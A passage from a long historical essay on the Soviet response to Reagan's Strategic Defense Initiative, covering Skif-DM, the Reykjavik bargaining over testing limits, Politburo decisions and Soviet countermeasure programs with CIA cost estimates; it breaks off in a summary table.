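Oberg also suggested that the Soviet military had built the craft and planned to launch it without telling Gorbachev. This is hard to believe, since Gorbachev's government had approved the faster schedule in July 1985 and the Politburo had made Skif one of its top space priorities by January 1986. Gorbachev may well have learned some of the technical details late, which would help explain the sudden restrictions in 1987.

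Skif-DM was more than an empty shell. It had real engines and a real control system, and its engineers had intended to test the aiming and exhaust systems of a future weapon. Smithsonian magazine argues that in 1986 the Soviet Union was closer than the United States to fielding a weapon in space. The Soviet Union was probably ahead in large spacecraft ready to launch, but both countries lacked a suitable laser, and launching the structure first did not bring a Soviet laser much closer.

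Podvig thinks the software error probably prevented a major diplomatic setback for Moscow, because a huge military spacecraft in orbit would have hurt the Soviet campaign against space weapons even with the experiments cancelled. The project had few defenders after the failure. Soviet governments rarely cancelled a weapon formally and usually let the money and political support run out. All work on the next Skif had stopped by September 1987, and Podvig finds no evidence that the other beam-weapon projects in SK-1000 continued beyond that year.

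## Bargaining over SDI, 1984 to 1989

While engineers worked on Skif and the other projects, Soviet diplomats tried to stop the American program by treaty. At first there were no talks, because the Soviet delegations had walked out late in 1983, when NATO's new missiles began arriving in Europe. The two governments did not agree to resume talks until November 1984.

### The return to the talks

In talking points from October 1986, quoted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, two members of Reagan's White House staff wrote that SDI "brought the Soviets back to the negotiating table."

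The best support for this claim is that Moscow insisted on discussing weapons in space. In the summer of 1984 it proposed talks on banning them. Washington accepted but wanted to discuss offensive missiles too, and Moscow refused. Reagan repeated his offer to discuss both at the United Nations in September, and a meeting at the Soviet General Staff on 27 October cleared the way for Moscow to accept. The new talks had separate tracks for space weapons, long-range forces and medium-range missiles. According to the US State Department, they opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, one day after Gorbachev became General Secretary.

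Podvig thinks SDI probably made it harder for Moscow to return to the arms talks. Soviet officials wanted to settle space weapons first because they thought, as Andropov had argued in 1983, that missile cuts depended on limits on defenses. Internal Soviet estimates did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985, after the decision to return. Moscow came back with essentially the same positions on missiles that it had held in 1983, and Podvig argues that it would have offered something in exchange if limiting SDI had been its main goal.

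The last argument is the weakest, because a negotiator who badly wants something may still offer nothing at first, and Moscow offered a great deal two years later. The internal estimates are stronger evidence. Moscow also had a simpler reason to return to the talks, since its walkout had failed to stop the missile deployments.

At the October meeting, someone suggested that the two sides could agree on missile cuts first but delay carrying them out until they had settled the question of space weapons. Soviet negotiators later called this kind of linkage "the package," and it shaped the next five years of bargaining.

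### Geneva and the doubts of 1986

Gorbachev and Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985. They agreed in principle to halve their long-range nuclear forces and declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, but they made no progress on SDI. The historian Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev could not tell whether SDI was a fantasy, a way to pressure Moscow into concessions, or cover for a first strike. He could ignore a fantasy and refuse to make concessions over a bluff, but stopping a real first-strike plan would be worth almost any concession.

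In March 1986, the same month he spoke of overcoming the "obsession" with SDI, Gorbachev leaned toward the second explanation. He told the Politburo that the American military industry was counting on Soviet fear to exhaust the country. In Zubok's translation, he suggested, "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!"

Gorbachev did not manage to stop. Before the next summit he warned his colleagues that the country could not afford a new round of the arms race, and that "we will lose it, because we are at the limit of our capabilities." By then he seems to have feared the cost of competing with SDI at least as much as SDI itself. That fear was reasonable, because his own defense industry had already persuaded him to approve the programs of July 1985.

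### What Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik

On 15 September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing a quick meeting in Iceland or London. The Americans expected little more than preparation for a later summit. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains both governments' records of the talks, which agree closely, and the American briefing papers, in which the Americans assumed that the best likely result was a compromise on missile warheads between their figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400.

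The two leaders met on 11 and 12 October. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev used the first session to present a package that went much further:

- Both sides would halve their long-range nuclear forces, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington.
- Both would remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe, and Moscow would stop counting British and French nuclear weapons against the American total.
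- Both would promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and would confine research and testing of space weapons to laboratories. They could go on testing the land-based defenses that the treaty allowed.

He also wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons and talks on ending nuclear tests. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the next morning's session records that he agreed to cut the medium-range missiles in Asia to 100 warheads, although he had wanted to leave them for later talks. He then asked when the Americans would start making concessions of their own.

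Zubok reports that American experts thought Gorbachev conceded more at Reykjavik than Moscow had in the previous 25 years. He had reasons besides stopping SDI for some of these concessions. He wanted deep cuts anyway, to free resources for reform at home, and eliminating medium-range missiles from Europe would also remove the Pershing II.

Gorbachev risked the agreement itself. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said there could be no cuts without a fixed period of commitment to the ABM Treaty, and Gorbachev added that the Americans had to treat his proposals as a package. If Reagan refused the limits on SDI, Gorbachev would go home without cuts that he badly wanted. He was prepared to make that sacrifice over a program that had no weapon to deploy.

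### The offer to share the technology

Reagan answered Soviet fears by promising to share the shield with Moscow. He proposed a new treaty that would take precedence over the ABM Treaty. If either country wanted to test beyond that treaty's limits, it would invite the other to watch. If the tests showed that a defense worked, its owner would have to share it, and the countries would have two years to negotiate the details and the elimination of ballistic missiles. Reagan argued that with those missiles gone, nobody could use the shield to support a first strike.

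Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take the offer to share SDI technology seriously. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the afternoon of 11 October, he pointed out that the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He said that sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

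Gorbachev had good reason to doubt that the United States would share SDI, even if he believed Reagan was sincere. Reagan had just over two years left in office, and later presidents, Congress and the armed forces would have to carry out his promise. The armed forces would have had strong reason to object, because an enemy who receives a working defense can study how to defeat it. The offer also favored the United States, which could begin testing in space at once, while the Soviet Union would receive its share only after the tests had succeeded.

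Savranskaya and Blanton think that if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer, he would have put pressure on Washington to deliver, against probable fierce opposition from the American military. Accepting might have embarrassed Reagan, but Gorbachev would have had to give up the limits on testing in exchange for a promise he did not expect the United States to keep.

In the same session Gorbachev said that SDI did not currently concern the Soviet Union militarily, because Moscow would answer it with different and cheaper measures. He said his difficulty was explaining to his people and allies why they should start disarming while the ABM Treaty was being destroyed. Negotiators often pretend not to care about what they want, so the remark proves little by itself, but it resembles what he had told the Politburo in private that March.

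### The word "laboratory"

By the last session, on the afternoon of 12 October, the two sides had exchanged written texts. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session gives the wording of both.

| Point | Soviet text | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Testing | No tests of space-based parts in space; research and testing only in laboratories | Research, development and testing "which is permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
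| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate the rest | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defenses unless they agree otherwise |

The difference over 1996 looked large because the American text would have left bombers in service, but the leaders got past it in a few minutes. Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." They then returned to testing, where they could not agree. Yonas reports that Kenneth Adelman, the American arms control official, counted twenty demands from Gorbachev that afternoon to keep SDI in the laboratory.

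The leaders disagreed about what the ABM Treaty already allowed. On the traditional reading, which the Office of Technology Assessment had used, neither country could test space-based defenses outside the laboratory. In October 1985 the Reagan administration had adopted a broader reading that would permit such tests of lasers and other weapons based on new physical principles. Under the American text, each side could keep following its own reading. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* later said that Gorbachev had tried to make the treaty more restrictive than it was. But for weapons in space, his limit was close to what most people had thought the treaty meant since 1972.

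Gorbachev argued that if the Americans could test in space for ten years, they would be ready to deploy a shield by the end. Reagan answered that by then there would be no missiles left to stop. His answer was fair for the tenth year but did not address the earlier years, when even an imperfect shield would matter more as the missile forces shrank. A country that had finished its tests could leave the ABM Treaty halfway through the cuts, when its rival was weakest. The promise to stay in the treaty for ten years was supposed to prevent this, so the argument depended on whether Gorbachev could trust that promise.

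Gorbachev may also have wanted time. His military advisers, as quoted by Yonas, advised him to delay the American program so that the Soviet Union could do similar work. The two motives are compatible, and the transcripts don't show whether he had one or both.

The limit would have hindered the American program less than the quarrel suggests, at least for beam weapons, which still needed years of basic research. It would have done more harm to the small interceptors that SDI's managers were starting to favor, since these could be ready for tests in space much sooner. Yonas writes that Shultz had advised Reagan before the summit to offer Moscow "the sleeves from our vest," meaning limits that would require the United States to give up nothing. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the arms negotiator Edward Rowny recalls that most of Reagan's advisers told the president he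 could accept Gorbachev's proposal, while Rowny and several others urged him to refuse.

Reagan's reasons were largely political. He had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and conservative critics were already attacking him. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he also believed Congress would not pay for a program confined to laboratories. He asked Gorbachev to give way on one word as a personal favor. In the Soviet record, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), Gorbachev replied that he could understand a favor for American farmers who wanted to sell more grain, but this was a matter of principle, and people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed. Klein quotes Reagan's diary: "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

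Even without this dispute, the agreement might not have survived. Savranskaya and Blanton found that a White House directive issued three weeks later left out what Reagan had said about eliminating all nuclear weapons. The American military chiefs warned that even giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces.

Gorbachev's position soon softened. When he last spoke on the subject, he had asked only for a ban on tests in space. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but still not in space. This was a real concession, and it came without any change in the American program. But Moscow still wanted to ban tests that Reagan had refused to rule out, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far when they conclude that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms. When Shevardnadze met Shultz in Vienna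 in November, Shultz would not discuss the new Soviet proposals about what the treaty allowed.

### Untying the package

The Politburo returned to the question on 26 February 1987. According to notes of the meeting, published as the Politburo's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gorbachev complained that the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, by then head of state, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package to get a partial agreement, though he called this a step backwards. Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, was more enthusiastic. He said cutting medium-range missiles would immediately win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defenses.

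Ligachev then asked what they would lose by it. Gorbachev answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI."

This is the clearest private evidence that he had been using the missiles as leverage against SDI. It is hard to reconcile with Podvig's view that Moscow treated SDI mainly as an obstacle to arms cuts. Podvig also finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI. The evidence does not strictly contradict that claim, because the SS-20s could not reach the United States and did not count as strategic. But at Reykjavik Gorbachev had offered to halve his strategic forces if Reagan accepted those limits, which most people would call a trade.

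By the end of the meeting Gorbachev had decided to give up this leverage. The immediate pressure was unrelated to SDI. The Soviet Union was ending a moratorium on nuclear tests that it had kept since 1985, and Gorbachev worried that this would damage its reputation. Shevardnadze said they had to do something to compensate. Gorbachev wondered aloud whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, but his adviser Anatoly Dobrynin thought the Americans would not want one.

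On 26 February 1987, Gorbachev planned to announce in mid-March that Moscow would separate medium-range missiles, but no other weapons, from SDI in the arms talks. He announced it on 28 February instead, and the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov explained the change to Paul Nitze in Geneva that same day. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987) reports that Vorontsov still wanted rapid progress on long-range and space weapons.

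### Why Moscow gave up the linkage

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, had just told an international forum in Moscow that the package tying missile cuts to limits on SDI was a mistake. He spoke in mid-February 1987, after the authorities had let him return from internal exile in December. He called a space shield a "Maginot line in space," after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He argued that the Soviet Union could overcome the shield cheaply, so it did not need limits on SDI before agreeing to cut missiles, and that the cuts would weaken American support for SDI.

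The notes do not show that Sakharov influenced the Politburo, although it acted less than two weeks later. Nobody in them mentions him or argues that the shield would fail. He also wanted to free strategic missiles from the package, which the Politburo did not do. Gorbachev's own scientists had been telling him for years that the shield would be easy to defeat. Sakharov's contribution was to say openly that Moscow could therefore stop insisting on limits.

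Politburo politics explains the decision better, but reformers did not impose it on hardliners. Gromyko and Ligachev, both from the more conservative wing, spoke for separation before Gorbachev agreed to it. The only recorded objection came from Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov, who reminded his colleagues about the French and British missiles. Gorbachev answered that there would be no war with Britain or France. Three months later a young West German landed a small plane beside the Kremlin, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to remove Sokolov. Zubok describes a purge that had replaced the entire top military command by the end of 1988. Later concessions therefore met less resistance.

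Congress meanwhile imposed some of the limits on SDI that Gorbachev had failed to win at Reykjavik. It kept cutting Reagan's funding requests, and late in 1987 it barred spending on tests that the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty did not allow. These limits made the Soviet demand for a treaty less urgent, since for the time being American law prevented the tests Gorbachev feared most. But Congress passed the ban on these tests months after the February 1987 decision, and the Politburo notes do not mention congressional votes. Gorbachev was also worried that Reagan would secure SDI's future before leaving office. The limits therefore explain Soviet patience in 1988 and 1989 better than they explain the February decision.

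Podvig puts the most weight on growing confidence in countermeasures. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo had asked for proposals on how to defeat an American missile defense. A Soviet planning memo from January 1987 already considered a bad case in which both countries halved their forces and the United States then left all the treaties. But the government did not approve the full countermeasure programs until that summer, so its confidence in February was based on plans.

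Giving up the medium-range missiles did not require much confidence in countermeasures. The SS-20s could not reach the United States, so giving them up left the Soviet Union just as able to penetrate an American shield, and it would remove the Pershings. Moscow lost only bargaining leverage, which had gained it nothing in four months. The argument about countermeasures applies much better to the strategic missiles, which Moscow did need to penetrate a shield and which it kept linked to SDI for another two and a half years.

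### Washington and Wyoming

According to Rowny, Soviet negotiators tried in the fall of 1987 to link progress on a treaty on medium-range missiles to American concessions on the ABM Treaty. They failed, and on 8 December Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington. It required the Soviet Union to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and it placed no limits on SDI. Ligachev was among those who defended the treaty at Soviet parliamentary hearings in February 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF ‘Hearings’*.

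In a joint statement at the Washington summit, the leaders told their negotiators to work out a promise to observe the ABM Treaty for a set period while conducting the research, development and testing that it permitted. Gorbachev had rejected almost the same wording at Reykjavik. It was easier to accept now because the statement referred to the treaty "as signed in 1972," which allowed Moscow to insist on the traditional reading. The statement also did not commit the Soviet Union to cut any strategic missiles, so Gorbachev risked much less if the Americans read the treaty differently. Podvig regards the summit as the point where Moscow effectively dropped SDI as an issue.

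Soviet negotiators still formally refused to conclude a treaty on strategic arms without an agreement on defenses. Shevardnadze dropped that condition in September 1989, when he met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming. Washington also considered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, a violation of the ABM Treaty, and Reagan had told Gorbachev at Reykjavik to knock it down. Shevardnadze promised Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle it.

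The Soviet Union still reserved the right to withdraw from a strategic arms treaty if the United States broke the ABM Treaty, and it repeated this warning when the two countries completed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had refused to begin cutting missiles until Reagan promised not to test in space. Under the new arrangement, the Soviet Union would begin the cuts and stop only if the United States carried out a forbidden test or deployed a shield.

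## Cheaper ways to defeat a missile shield

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended, the Politburo gave the military and the defense industry two tasks, according to records Podvig found in the Kataev papers. The Ministry of Defense had to propose a structure for the Soviet nuclear forces in case the two countries agreed to cut them. The ministry and the weapons industry also had to speed up work on countermeasures to an American missile defense, particularly its space-based parts. The tasks were related because if the Soviet Union gave up half its missiles, it would need a larger share of the rest to get through.

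Under the asymmetric response, Moscow would defeat a shield by cheaper means instead of building its own. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) reports that Soviet studies begun soon after Reagan's speech had already found it quicker, easier and less risky to counter SDI than to copy it. The Soviet government nevertheless approved a copy first, in July 1985. By 1987, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, Moscow had little confidence that it could compete with the United States in space-based defenses for at least another decade.

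### The two programs of 1987

The ministries took their proposals to the Defense Council in July 1987, and the government approved them soon afterwards. Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") covered missiles that could survive an attack and penetrate a defense. Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") covered anti-satellite weapons. The Ministry of General Machine Building ran the missile program and the Ministry of Radio Industry ran the anti-satellite one. The same two ministries had divided the 1985 program between them.

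Much of the work predated the request. Protivodeystviye seems to have grown out of SP-2000, a broad plan to modernize the Soviet strategic forces. Most of SP-2000 dealt with protecting land-based missiles and getting them past space-based defenses, but it also included two new submarine missiles, cruise missiles harder to detect by radar, and a scheme to launch long-range cruise missiles from transport helicopters. None of this work was rushed. The designers of the missile upgrades had until 1988 or 1989 to produce drafts and had no date for flight tests.

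Kontseptsiya-R included Kontakt, the missile launched from a fighter, and IS-MU, an upgrade of the first Soviet anti-satellite weapon. Engineers had been working on both since at least 1984. One project, Amulet, does look new. It was a non-nuclear interceptor that would let Moscow's missile defense hit satellites in low orbits.

The Politburo's request therefore mainly organized and accelerated existing work on countermeasures. Podvig writes that Soviet planners' assessments by then drew on detailed knowledge of what the American systems were supposed to do, which nobody could have had in 1983.

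### A shorter boost phase

The obvious way to protect a missile during its boost phase is to burn the fuel faster. American intelligence thought that within five to seven years, a concerted Soviet effort could produce missiles that burned for less than 100 to 125 seconds.

The effect on the defender is much larger than the change in burn time. Suppose an interceptor flies at 6 kilometers per second and leaves its satellite 60 seconds after the missile lifts off, which allows time for sensors to detect the launch and for someone to give the order.

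1. If the missile burns for 300 seconds, the interceptor has 240 seconds to reach it and can cover 1,440 kilometers.
2. If the missile burns for 100 seconds, the interceptor has 40 seconds and can cover 240 kilometers.
3. The reach is 6 times shorter, so the area that each satellite guards is 36 times smaller, and the defender needs about 36 times as many satellites.
4. A circle with a radius of 1,440 kilometers covers about 1/78 of the earth's surface. If the satellites are spread evenly, 78 of them keep an average of one within reach of a given launch site. Against the faster missile it takes about 2,800.

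The calculation assumes that interceptors reach full speed at once, ignores the satellites' height, and spaces the satellites evenly over the globe. Engineers would instead choose orbits that pass more often over Soviet missile fields, which would reduce both totals without much changing the ratio between them. Including the satellites' height makes defense harder. If the satellites orbit at 400 kilometers and the missile burns out at 100, an interceptor has to travel at least 300 kilometers, so interceptors with a reach of 240 kilometers would fail regardless of their number.

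The factor of 36 is sensitive to small changes in burn time and delay. It falls to about 14 if the missile burns for 125 seconds. If the defender cuts the delay to 30 seconds, it falls to about 15 against the 100-second missile. A faster interceptor would shrink both fleets but would not change the ratio between them.

A fast-burning missile has drawbacks too. The CIA thought such a missile would need a new motor, a different kind of fuel and a quicker upper stage to release the warheads, and might lose payload or accuracy. According to Podvig, Soviet designers expected the losses from their countermeasures to be insignificant. In 1987 the CIA had no evidence that anyone was developing such a missile to counter SDI, although Soviet burn times were getting shorter anyway as rocket technology improved.

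### Splitting, spinning and shielding the missile

The most unusual idea in Protivodeystviye was the "modular" missile. Designers studied giving the heavy SS-18 eight second stages side by side, and the SS-24 between five and ten. After the first stage burned out, the second stages would separate and keep climbing as independent rockets. A hundred SS-18s would become 800 targets within the boost phase, and an interceptor that hit one would destroy only one or two warheads instead of ten. The Soviets estimated no significant loss of payload, but they only studied the design, and the missile would still have been a single large target until its first stage burned out.

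Other measures protected missiles against lasers. A laser heats only the side of the missile that faces it. If the missile spins, the heat spreads around its whole circumference, which is π times its width, so the laser needs up to three times as long. To get the full benefit, the missile has to complete at least one turn while the beam is on it. The 25-megawatt laser in the earlier example needed only a third of a second at 1,000 kilometers, so the missile would have to spin about three times a second. A weaker laser would need more time, so a slow roll would be enough.

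Designers also considered covering missiles with heat-absorbing material. A layer weighing one gram per square centimeter would add about 3 tons to a missile the size of the SS-18, which is roughly 3 meters wide and 34 long. Most of that weight would be on the first stage, which drops away early, so the missile would lose much less than 3 tons of payload. Spinning and shielding would do little against the interceptors in SDI's first phase, which would ram their targets.

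Part of the program was meant to protect missiles on the ground rather than help them penetrate a shield. It included plans to strengthen SS-18 silos to withstand 300 times normal air pressure, to house SS-24s in shelters, and to put small missiles in silos 0.5 to 1 kilometer apart instead of the usual 6 to 10, so that the first nuclear explosions would wreck the attacking warheads that followed. Such measures also make a leaky shield less effective. In the earlier invented example, if better silos let 1,500 warheads instead of 500 survive a first strike, 1,000 would get through the same shield.

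### Decoys and gliding warheads

Once a missile's engines stop, no air slows anything it releases, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender has to tell them apart or shoot at everything. Decoys work best with a short boost phase, because the missile has to survive long enough to release them. According to the CIA, SDI's second phase, then planned for 1996 to 1998, would have added sensors to distinguish warheads from decoys.

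A gliding warhead avoids most of this coast through space. An ordinary warhead rises to perhaps 1,000 kilometers and falls along a curve that a computer can predict from a few radar readings. A glider drops back into the upper atmosphere early and flies most of its route there, where it can turn. It also stays below the radar's horizon longer. A ground radar can detect an object at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers from about 3,400 kilometers away, but one at 50 kilometers from only about 800. At 6 kilometers per second, a glider covers those 800 kilometers in a little over two minutes.

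Albatros was a proposed Soviet long-range missile with a gliding warhead, which the government approved on 9 February 1987. Its designers, the NPO Mashinostroyeniya bureau, presented it as a way to defeat the American shield. Podvig notes that this was the only missile design bureau without a long-range missile in development, and that Albatros was a way to get one. The glider also didn't solve the problem that most worried Soviet planners about SDI, because a space-based defense could still attack the rocket carrying it up.

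### Attacking the satellites

Satellites are easier to hit than missiles because they follow known paths for years and the attacker chooses when to strike. The attacker needs to destroy only the few within reach of the missile fields at launch, which might open a gap long enough for one mass attack. The CIA pointed out that the Soviet Union would need many more anti-satellite weapons to launch its missiles in several waves, because new satellites would keep arriving overhead. It would also need more if the satellites could defend themselves.

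A space mine is a satellite that stays near its target and explodes on command. Kamin, part of the 1985 program, was the Soviet project to build one. A mine avoids the problem of reaching its target in time, but it has to be in position during peacetime, when the other side can see it and object. The CIA gave the example of a force of 60 mines with small nuclear warheads in very high orbits. Such a force would have violated the Outer Space Treaty, while Moscow was accusing the American program of violating a different treaty.

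Ground-based weapons avoided that difficulty but were slower. Soviet designers estimated that Naryad-V, an interceptor launched by a converted SS-19 missile, would take between 30 minutes and 7 hours to reach its target, presumably depending on the height of the target's orbit. Soviet forces would therefore have had to attack satellites well before launching their missiles, which would have warned the United States. The CIA considered the older IS weapon the least effective of the near-term Soviet options because American satellites would have time to move away or shoot back.

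### Nitze's test

The Reagan administration had set its own standard for whether such countermeasures would defeat the purpose of a shield. Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, listed by the US State Department as "On the Road to a More Stable Peace." *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk, recounts the speech's three conditions for a defense. It had to work, survive attack, and be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than adding the offense needed to beat it. Nitze said the United States would not deploy the technology if it failed these tests.

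The third condition is hard for weapons in orbit to meet. In the worked example, each additional missile launched from the same site at the same moment requires one more interceptor within reach, and therefore 78 more in orbit. The defense meets the condition only if an interceptor, including its share of the satellite and the launch, costs less than 1/78 as much as a missile. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, the limit is about 1/2,800. The real requirement would have been easier to meet, because the Soviet missile fields were spread across a continent and one interceptor could cover several of them. Interceptors on the ground don't have this problem.

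Krepon thinks Nitze and Shultz chose the conditions because the ambitious defenses could not meet them and SDI's supporters could hardly object to such sensible rules. The conditions also gave Soviet officials a reason to advertise cheap countermeasures, since if the American government believed the claims, its own rule would bar it from deploying the shield.

Public Soviet claims about the cost of countering SDI varied widely. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cites a Soviet source who said in January 1985, a month before Nitze spoke, that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as SDI. That December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*, Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet response would be twice as "cost-effective" as SDI, which would put the cost nearer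 50 percent. He also said that the Soviet Union was not getting involved in "adventures" like SDI, although his government had approved a large research program to match it five months earlier.

SDI's supporters thought the countermeasures would be more expensive and less effective than critics said. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* (1985) made that case, and the CIA partly agreed. In November 1987 the agency estimated, in 1982 rubles, what it would cost the Soviet Union to buy various responses over ten years.

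| Response | What the CIA priced | Cost (billion rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| More long-range missiles | Full production of three types, carrying about 11,500 warheads | 73 |
| Going around the shield | 320 bombers, tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 |
| Converted SS-20s to hit satellites | 200 missiles and their radars | 3 |
| Larger anti-satellite force | 700 to 1,200 interceptors and their radars | 16 to 25 |
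| Space mines | 60, with launches | 6 |
| Nationwide missile defense | 3,200 ground-based interceptors | 50 |

The CIA expected Moscow to spend some of the money in the first two rows anyway, including about half the sum for missiles and 14 billion rubles of the sum for bombers. The agency thought a limited package of these weapons would cost less than 35 billion rubles and have only a modest effect on the economy. A full response, with advanced technology and a larger Soviet missile defense, could cost well over 100 billion rubles. The CIA concluded that Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer probably understated the difficulty of anything beyond the limited package. It did not judge whether any of the weapons would work.

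Soviet planners made lower estimates in private. Podvig (2013) writes that they expected technical countermeasures to cost no more than 5 percent as much as their own version of SDI. His later article on the Kataev papers shows that this figure covers fewer countermeasures than it appears to, because the documents give a relative cost only for Kontseptsiya-R, the group of anti-satellite and surveillance projects already compared with D-20 and SK-1000. Its cost works out at less than 1 percent of the combined cost of D-20 and SK-1000.

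That source gives no comparable figure for the missile countermeasures. The programs it covers were also mainly development programs, so its estimate probably leaves out the cost of buying weapons in large numbers, which the CIA was trying to measure. In both sets of figures, anti-satellite weapons were the cheap option. The cheapest option on the CIA's list soon became unavailable, because a month later Gorbachev signed the treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20s.

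The more important saving came from timing. The Soviet missile forces were in the middle of a modernization that had begun around 1983, and the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. Podvig explains that Protivodeystviye fitted the countermeasures into that schedule. Soviet leaders could wait to see whether the United States built a defense, then add the countermeasures they needed when they replaced their missiles, as they already planned to do. This made them more confident about cutting their forces while SDI continued.

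Podvig argues that SDI encouraged Soviet investment in missiles, whereas some of its supporters had hoped a shield would discourage it. He points to several projects the Soviet Union started for missiles that could beat a defense. This is strong evidence that SDI did not discourage investment, but weaker evidence that it caused additional missiles, since much of the work was part of a modernization already under way.

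### What survived

The Soviet Union never deployed the countermeasures in Protivodeystviye. They were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and neither happened in the 1980s. Three projects from the wider group, Albatros, Naryad-V and IS-MU, reached flight tests by 1990.

The missile part of Albatros failed to win approval, and the government cancelled it in September 1989. The government ordered a simpler missile with one warhead instead. The Yuzhnoye bureau in Ukraine would build the silo version and the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology the truck-mounted version. Yuzhnoye had a prototype ready to fly by 1991, but the Soviet Union broke up and Russia moved the whole project to Moscow. Russia put the first two of the resulting missiles, called Topol-M, in silos in 1997 and brought the first truck-mounted regiment into service in 2006.

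NPO Mashinostroyeniya kept the gliding warhead. Engineers flew it twice in 1990 and again in 1991 and 1992, then stopped for more than a decade. Russia tested it again in February 2004. The SDI shield it was first meant to defeat had never been built, and officials now presented it as an answer to the missile defense that the United States was then planning. The program later became known as Project 4202. In December 2019, nearly 33 years after the approval of Albatros, Russia announced that the weapon had entered service under the name Avangard.

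IS-MU faced greater diplomatic obstacles than technical ones. Andropov's 1983 moratorium still prevented tests, and in 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to strengthen its negotiating position by ending the project. The industry replied that the country would need the weapon to destroy American missile-defense satellites, or at least as something to bargain with. The industry prevailed, and the armed forces accepted IS-MU for service in April 1991. Russia retired it in August 1993.

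In early 1990 officials discussed deploying as many as a hundred Naryad-V interceptors. The weapon's designers flew it once, in a suborbital flight on 20 November 1990. Its upper stage later became the civilian Briz-K, which helps put satellites into orbit. Podvig thinks Russia preserved the anti-satellite part and could probably revive it. Kontakt, Kamin, Amulet and the orbiting interceptor Kaskad were still nominally active in 1990, but he finds no sign of progress on any of them after the Soviet collapse.

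### The forecast of September 1983

Six months after Reagan's speech, American intelligence agencies tried to predict the Soviet response in the CIA's *Possible Soviet Responses to the U.S. Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983). Thomson (2000), one of the drafters, described how they did it in *Re*, a post in an online discussion. Thomson also quotes the forecast's economic warning that if Moscow tried to deploy new advanced systems on top of its planned modernization, it would need significantly more money and face difficult choices.

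Thomson was a technical analyst with no training in economics, and he had written those lines as placeholders. He asked the agencies' economists for something better, but none would provide it, so the placeholders went out as the agreed judgment of American intelligence. They still gave the economy more weight than a major estimate of that February, according to which domestic economic difficulties would not much affect Soviet strategic forces.

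The warning was sensible, but it was never tested because Moscow did not try to deploy the advanced systems. By 1987 the CIA had estimated how much Moscow could spend on countering SDI, assuming that the Soviet economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year in the 1990s and that defense would keep its share. If other military spending grew by 2 percent a year, Moscow would have about 40 billion rubles for countering SDI over the decade, enough for the limited package but not for the full response. If that other spending grew by more than 2.5 percent a year, nothing would be left.

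The 1983 forecast also covered a "far term, from 2005 onward," in which the Soviets would refine their earlier measures. Thomson quotes the phrase to show how little anyone expected a Soviet collapse. He says an analyst who raised even a tiny chance of one at a meeting in 1983 or 1985 would have looked like a crank. The forecast was more accurate about weapons, since by 2005 Russian engineers were working on the glider that their predecessors had first flown in 1990.

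## What drove the Soviet response

The table lists the main Soviet responses in order. Each delay is the time between a response and the event that most plausibly triggered it.

| Response | Date | Nearest trigger | Delay | Cost to Moscow | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andropov's protest | 26 March 1983 | Reagan's speech | 3 days | Almost nothing | Andropov |
| Velikhov's review of beam weapons | 1983 | Reagan's speech | Weeks or months | Experts' time | Military-Industrial Commission |
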